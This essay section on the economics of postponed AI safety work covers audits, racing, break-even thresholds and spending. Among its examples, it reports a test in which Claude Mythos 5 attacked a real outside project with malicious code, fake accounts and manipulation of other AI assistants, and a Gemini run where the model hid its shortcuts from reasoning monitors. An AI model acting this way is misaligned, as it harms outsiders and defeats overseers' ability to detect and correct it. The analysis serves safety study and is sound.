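An outside auditor could give insurers and courts some of the information they lack. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for controls that monitor each company's models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee that oversees the results.

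On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. Each company must form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, but faces no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

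A deadline lets outsiders see whether a company has kept its promise, which they couldn't easily do with OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract before anyone has settled the standards the auditor will apply. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to anger a client. Gan notes that the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so the hospital and its insurer might never see them.

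Gan also argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still lead to more safety work. If every developer in his model raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the developers would also put more into capability research. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would lower the risk to about 4%.

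### Can developers agree on limits?

Several developers say they want to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established companies.

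Voicing support doesn't commit a developer to anything. In Gan's model, even a voluntary pledge to keep to the 69-month pace wouldn't hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. A limit would have to bind every developer, and a developer that secretly broke it would still improve its odds of winning the prize.

Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that abandons pacing can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A limit would therefore have to cover unreleased models. Auditors with access to those models could shorten the time before the rival responds.

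Gan finds that open publication could also slow the race. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have to account for all the hazard its research added. Developers would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, however, developers publish late and leave out private research, and the findings they publish also reach foreign rivals.

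Tan suggests that rivals could agree to share the prize instead. In the worked example, the first rival would wait as long as is best for the two combined only if the second received about 48% of the prize. A company that expects to win has little reason to sign such an agreement.

Competition law is another obstacle. Gan points out that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among competitors to delay better products would probably raise more, so developers may need government permission to bind one another to a limit.

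## Which postponed safety tasks can be given a price?

An AI developer's list of postponed safety work might include an unwritten technical report and an untested ability to help build a weapon. The developer can price the report about as well as a software team prices a refactoring. It can't price the weapons test that way, though it may still be able to decide whether to run it. (Worked figures in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

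Two checks help to sort postponed safety tasks. The first, from *Strategic Technical Debt*, is whether any of the cost would still have been paid if the project ended tomorrow. If not, the debt is strategic, and if so, it is toxic. Either kind is also epistemic if it spoils the evidence for a later decision. The second check is whether the task meets the six conditions for a useful option price, which cover the benefit, the cost, the decision date, the worst outcome, the right to stop and the evidence for the probabilities. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari wrote their question for start-ups' code, so applying it to safety work extends their idea.

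| Postponed task | Kind of debt | What decides whether a price is possible | Can the developer price it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for an unreleased model | Strategic, because a scrapped model needs none | All six conditions can hold until release | Yes |
| Safeguards for a feature that may be cancelled | Strategic while the feature is switched off | Somebody must be able to hold back the launch | Yes, if the launch really waits |
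| Repeat tests after an update | Toxic and epistemic once customers have the update | Past tests give probabilities only for common faults | Partly |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Epistemic, and toxic while anyone can use the model | The probability is a guess and the loss may have no limit | No, but it can calculate a break-even |
| Monitoring of models used inside the company | Toxic and epistemic, even if no release follows | The worst outcome has no clear limit | The cost, but not the benefit |
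| Basic alignment research | Strategic for future models, toxic if a current model relies on it | The cost is unknown, success is hard to measure and no date forces a decision | No |

### Work that nobody may need

Suppose it takes 30 person-days to document a model now. If the team waits until the company decides to release the model, the job will take 40, because people will have to reconstruct what they did. At a 60% chance of release, documenting later takes 24 person-days on average, so the team should wait. Documenting now is better only if the chance of release is above 75%. A company that has trained and shelved many models can check its own record to see whether its chance of release is usually above 75%.

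The team should still save its training logs as it goes, because nobody can reconstruct a lost log. The argument for waiting also holds only until release, because before then the few outsiders who need to know about the system are mostly testers, whom the company can brief. Tukur warns that missing documentation limits what outsiders can understand about a system's design and logic. Google's detailed report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came about three months after the public got access to the model, so this argument would not have justified that delay.

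Safeguards for an uncertain feature work in much the same way. Suppose a developer may let its model make payments, and there is a 40% chance that it will launch the feature. Spending limits and fraud checks take 80 person-days. If the developer builds them only after deciding to launch, it also holds up the launch, which costs the equivalent of another 60. Waiting costs

$$0.4 \times (80 + 60) = 56$$

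on average, which is less than 80, so the developer should wait.

That answer assumes that managers will keep their promise to hold back the launch until the safeguards are ready, and the price is only as reliable as that promise. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that they will launch the feature at once, and that fraud will then cost customers the equivalent of 500 person-days before the safeguards are ready. The average cost of waiting rises to 100 person-days, so the developer should build the safeguards now.

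### Tests after an update

An update can make old test results obsolete while customers still rely on them. This debt is toxic because any harm the untested version had already done would remain even if the company closed tomorrow. The company can avoid the debt by repeating the tests before it releases the update.

For common faults, a company with good records can still calculate whether a quick test is worthwhile. Suppose it has repeated its tests after 200 minor updates and found a fault in four of them, or 2%. Each test costs £20,000. If a typical fault causes £500,000 of wrong bookings that the company can refund, each test prevents £10,000 of losses on average, and the company can reasonably test several updates together. If a typical fault costs £5 million, each test prevents £100,000 of losses on average and should come first.

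This calculation is of little use for estimating the risk of rare disasters. Suppose none of the 200 tests had found a fault. The statistical rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials, would put the upper limit on the fault rate at roughly 1.5% with 95% confidence. A true rate of one in a million would very probably have produced the same clean record, so the company couldn't tell the two rates apart.

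### Harm without a release

A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is evidence against treating the monitoring of a model inside the company as strategic debt, even if the model never reaches customers. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst run, the model attacked a real software project unrelated to the task. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants.

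AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The attack came from a test, with no customer involved, so cancelling a release would not have prevented it. Anthropic later discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into an outside system during a test in January 2026.

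The AISI case didn't involve postponed work. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and had switched off the model's hacking safeguards to test its abilities. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed this incident and its own to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it carry on, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

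AISI's researchers then investigated the model's reasoning in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They restarted the task from edited summaries of the model's earlier progress, with simulated tools that couldn't reach the internet, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. The more of this information they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

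These results make the benefit of monitoring hard to price. A monitor that only questioned Mythos 5 would have received reassuring answers while the attack went ahead. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also fail. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning contained excuses for it.

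The cost is much easier to measure than the benefit. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins, a cheap first scan picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) for Claude to review. A company can budget for both stages, but it doesn't know what share of serious harm they would prevent.

### When the evidence is spoiled

A developer that postpones a dangerous-capability evaluation delays both the spending and the information the evaluation would provide. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari conclude that a team that deliberately takes shortcuts must not take shortcuts in its measurements.

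In October 2026, Google described a clear case of spoiled evidence in its published safety work on the model Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well without doing the task properly) had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

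| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Undisclosed shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while disclosed ones fell from 89 to 80. Someone counting only disclosed shortcuts would have thought the model's behaviour had improved slightly, and someone searching for telltale words would have thought it had improved a lot.

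The penalty in the Google run was a mistake, not postponed work. Dragan and Popa (2026) use it in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But it damages later decisions in a similar way to a postponed evaluation. In both cases, a manager who looks for warning signs finds few, and their absence is not evidence of safety. The Google run is arguably worse, because a manager with no evaluation at least knows that the results are missing.

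### Alignment research passes one check and fails the other

Postponed basic alignment research for future models seems to be strategic debt. If the developer closed tomorrow, it would never build those models, and nobody would suffer from the missing research. The developer still can't price the debt, because the science is unsolved and no event forces a decision until a dangerous model already exists.

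Unlike a start-up, a developer racing against rivals may also keep going even if the research fails, and outsiders will then bear much of the loss. If a current model's safety claim relies on the missing research, the debt is already toxic.

A company can sometimes price a decision within a research programme without pricing safety itself. Suppose it plans a £2 million alignment project, and a £200,000 pilot study has an even chance of showing that the approach can't work. The pilot would save £1 million on average, or £800,000 after its own cost. This figure doesn't depend on what a working method would be worth, as long as the pilot never rejects a good one and the delay does no harm. The company can use such estimates to help choose among projects, but not to decide how much alignment research to do.

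### What would make a six-week evaluation worthwhile?

A developer that can't price an evaluation can still calculate how effective it would have to be. Suppose a six-week evaluation would delay a release at a cost of $120 million, and could avert a disaster costing $100 billion. It pays if it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than

$$\frac{120 \text{ million}}{100 \text{ billion}} = 0.12 \text{ percentage points}.$$

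The developer's experts think the evaluation would lower the probability by between 0.01 and 1 percentage point, which makes the benefit worth between $10 million and $1 billion. The result would be a net loss of $110 million at the low end and a net gain of $880 million at the high end, so the estimate is too wide to determine whether the evaluation is worth running.

Taking the middle of the range doesn't settle whether the evaluation is worthwhile either, because the range has two natural midpoints. The arithmetic midpoint, about 0.5 points, is well above the threshold, but the geometric midpoint, 0.1 points (ten times the low estimate and a tenth of the high one), is just below it. If only the two ends of the range were possible, the evaluation would be worthwhile if the high end had more than about an 11% chance. People who agree on the range can therefore disagree about the evaluation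 because they give different weight to the high end.

It helps to break the estimate into parts. An evaluation prevents a disaster only if the model has a dangerous ability, the test finds it, the developer acts on the result, and the ability would otherwise have led to disaster. With chances of 5%, 50%, 50% and 10%, the reduction is

$$0.05 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.125 \text{ percentage points},$$

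which is barely enough. If each of the four figures could be half or double the true one, the reduction could be anywhere from about 0.008 to 2 points. The breakdown therefore doesn't make the answer more certain, but it does reveal something the developer can control. If managers commit in advance to act on a bad result, and would keep the commitment, the reduction doubles to 0.25 points and the evaluation clearly pays on these figures.

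The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A company that could itself lose only $20 billion would need a reduction of 0.6 points to justify the same delay. That is five times the threshold for society, and most of the experts' estimates may fall between the two thresholds.

### How good are the probabilities?

In late 2026, nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe precisely enough to settle a case like this one. Experts' estimates range from about 1% or less to the 75% in the AI Futures Project's example. Even with an accurate overall estimate, a developer would not know how much one more evaluation would reduce the risk. A clean record doesn't help much either, because by the rule of three, a developer would need about 2,500 comparable releases without a disaster to show that the chance of one is below 0.12% per release.

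Records of smaller incidents are more informative, but the incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic found three break-ins in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Its wider search of 481 million transcripts found four, or one in 120 million. To forecast the next break-in, the company has to decide which set of transcripts its future work will resemble, and that choice changes the rate about 2,500-fold.

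Another approach is to put models in simulated situations and count how often they misbehave. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and recorded how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
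| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

If the figures are taken literally, Mythos 5.1 is 200 times less likely to attack than Mythos 5. But the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to recognise that somebody was testing their alignment, while Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. The figure for GPT-6 Astra might be too high, because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently with real ones.

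A low rate also isn't always reassuring. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but according to its reasoning, this was mainly because it had met or expected practical obstacles. A model like this might attack more often where the obstacles are smaller. These tests are good evidence that the behaviour is possible and isn't confined to one company's models, but they don't give the probability that a developer needs for the break-even calculation.

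Expert review hasn't filled the gap. METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard rate.

Some decisions about safety work can be made without a precise probability of catastrophe. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks whether extra computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. In his main example, taking it from customers, most heavily at the start, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and the same policy lowers a starting chance of 25% to 14%. The rule for choosing between the two sources is the same in both cases, so people who disagree about the size of the danger could still agree on where the computing power should come from.

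### How much should society spend?

The economist Charles Jones asked the question for a whole country. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies use as the value of preventing one death. On that figure, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. His formula for the best level of spending is

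$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v.$$

Here *s* is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, and *δ* is the probability of extinction. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *v*, the right side is 1.8%, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

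Jones's full model accounts for diminishing returns to spending. The baseline assumes a 1% risk over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model counts only people alive today.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP |
| The risk is below about 0.24% | Nothing |
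| A year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk | Nothing |

The two limits for spending nothing come from solving Jones's equation with his other baseline values. When Jones varied the inputs at random, the best level of spending averaged more than 8% of GDP and was at least 1% in most cases.

The bottom row matters most to a developer. Even people who agree that the risk of extinction is 1% can reject the spending if they think it would achieve little. Jones assumed the effectiveness figure, and the lack of evidence for it is the same gap that Gan found.

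In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to eliminate existential risk from AI, even if that risk is near the bottom of experts' estimates. That amount is therefore an upper limit on what society should pay for research that might remove only part of the risk.

Jones also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he grants there's little reason to think that amount was right. His results are a strong argument that total spending on safety is too low, because they hold for a wide range of inputs even without counting future generations. But they don't show whether a developer should run a particular six-week evaluation, or whether a monitor would do more good for the same money.

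### Price, threshold, date or limit?

A developer that can't find a reliable price has at least three other ways to decide when to do postponed work. It can calculate a break-even threshold, as with the six-week evaluation. It can set a dated trigger, which requires the work by a certain day or before a certain event. Or it can accept a fixed risk limit, such as the ceiling on monthly hazard in Gan's model.

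| Method | What somebody has to estimate | Main weakness | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | The cost, the benefit and the probabilities | Precise figures can hide guesses | Documentation, and safeguards for uncertain features |
| Break-even threshold | The cost and the possible loss, then whether the work would lower the risk by enough | People who want to launch may guess low | Dangerous-capability evaluations |
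| Dated trigger | How long the work takes | The company may move the date or redefine the event | Repeat tests, internal monitoring and reviews of alignment research |
| Fixed risk limit | The total hazard rate | Nobody can measure the rate reliably | A company's overall risk, if measurement improves |

A dated trigger requires the least evidence. A company could require working monitors before any employee uses a new model, or withdraw an update if its repeat tests are not complete within seven days. An outsider with access to the records can check whether the company followed either rule without estimating a probability. The debt card has an entry for such triggers.

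The trigger should normally be an event, such as a new tool or a large rise in capability, because a calendar date may come after the danger does. Ignoring it must also have a consequence. Anthropic could freely postpone its security study because it had set the deadline itself. A trigger also doesn't show how much work is enough. If a rule only requires testing before release, a company could comply with an afternoon of tests.

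A fixed limit addresses the total risk, which the other methods do not. Under those methods, three developers could each skip an evaluation that falls just short of break-even and together create a risk that the public would never accept. But a limit can allow more risk than it appears to. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1% chance of catastrophe per company per month. If three companies stayed at that limit for a year, the combined chance would be about 30%. A minimum share of computing power for safety research would be easier to enforce, though Gan notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research.

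Gan compares the choice between a break-even threshold and a fixed limit on risk to an older problem in economics, whether to regulate with prices or quantities. A developer that uses the threshold knows the most it will pay for a given reduction in risk, but not how much risk will remain. If it uses the limit instead, it knows how much risk is allowed but not how long it will have to wait.

A developer can combine a trigger with a threshold. Suppose the trigger is a rule that forbids release until the developer has run an evaluation, and each week of delay costs $20 million. The first two weeks would cost $40 million and lower the probability of the $100 billion disaster by 0.08 percentage points, a benefit of $80 million. The next four would cost $80 million and lower it by another 0.03 points, a benefit of $30 million. The full six weeks would cost $120 million for a benefit of $110 million,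 so a developer who looked only at the total might be tempted to skip the evaluation. The rule ensures that the evaluation happens, and the threshold helps set its length, although the estimates of 0.08 and 0.03 are as uncertain as the ones they replace.
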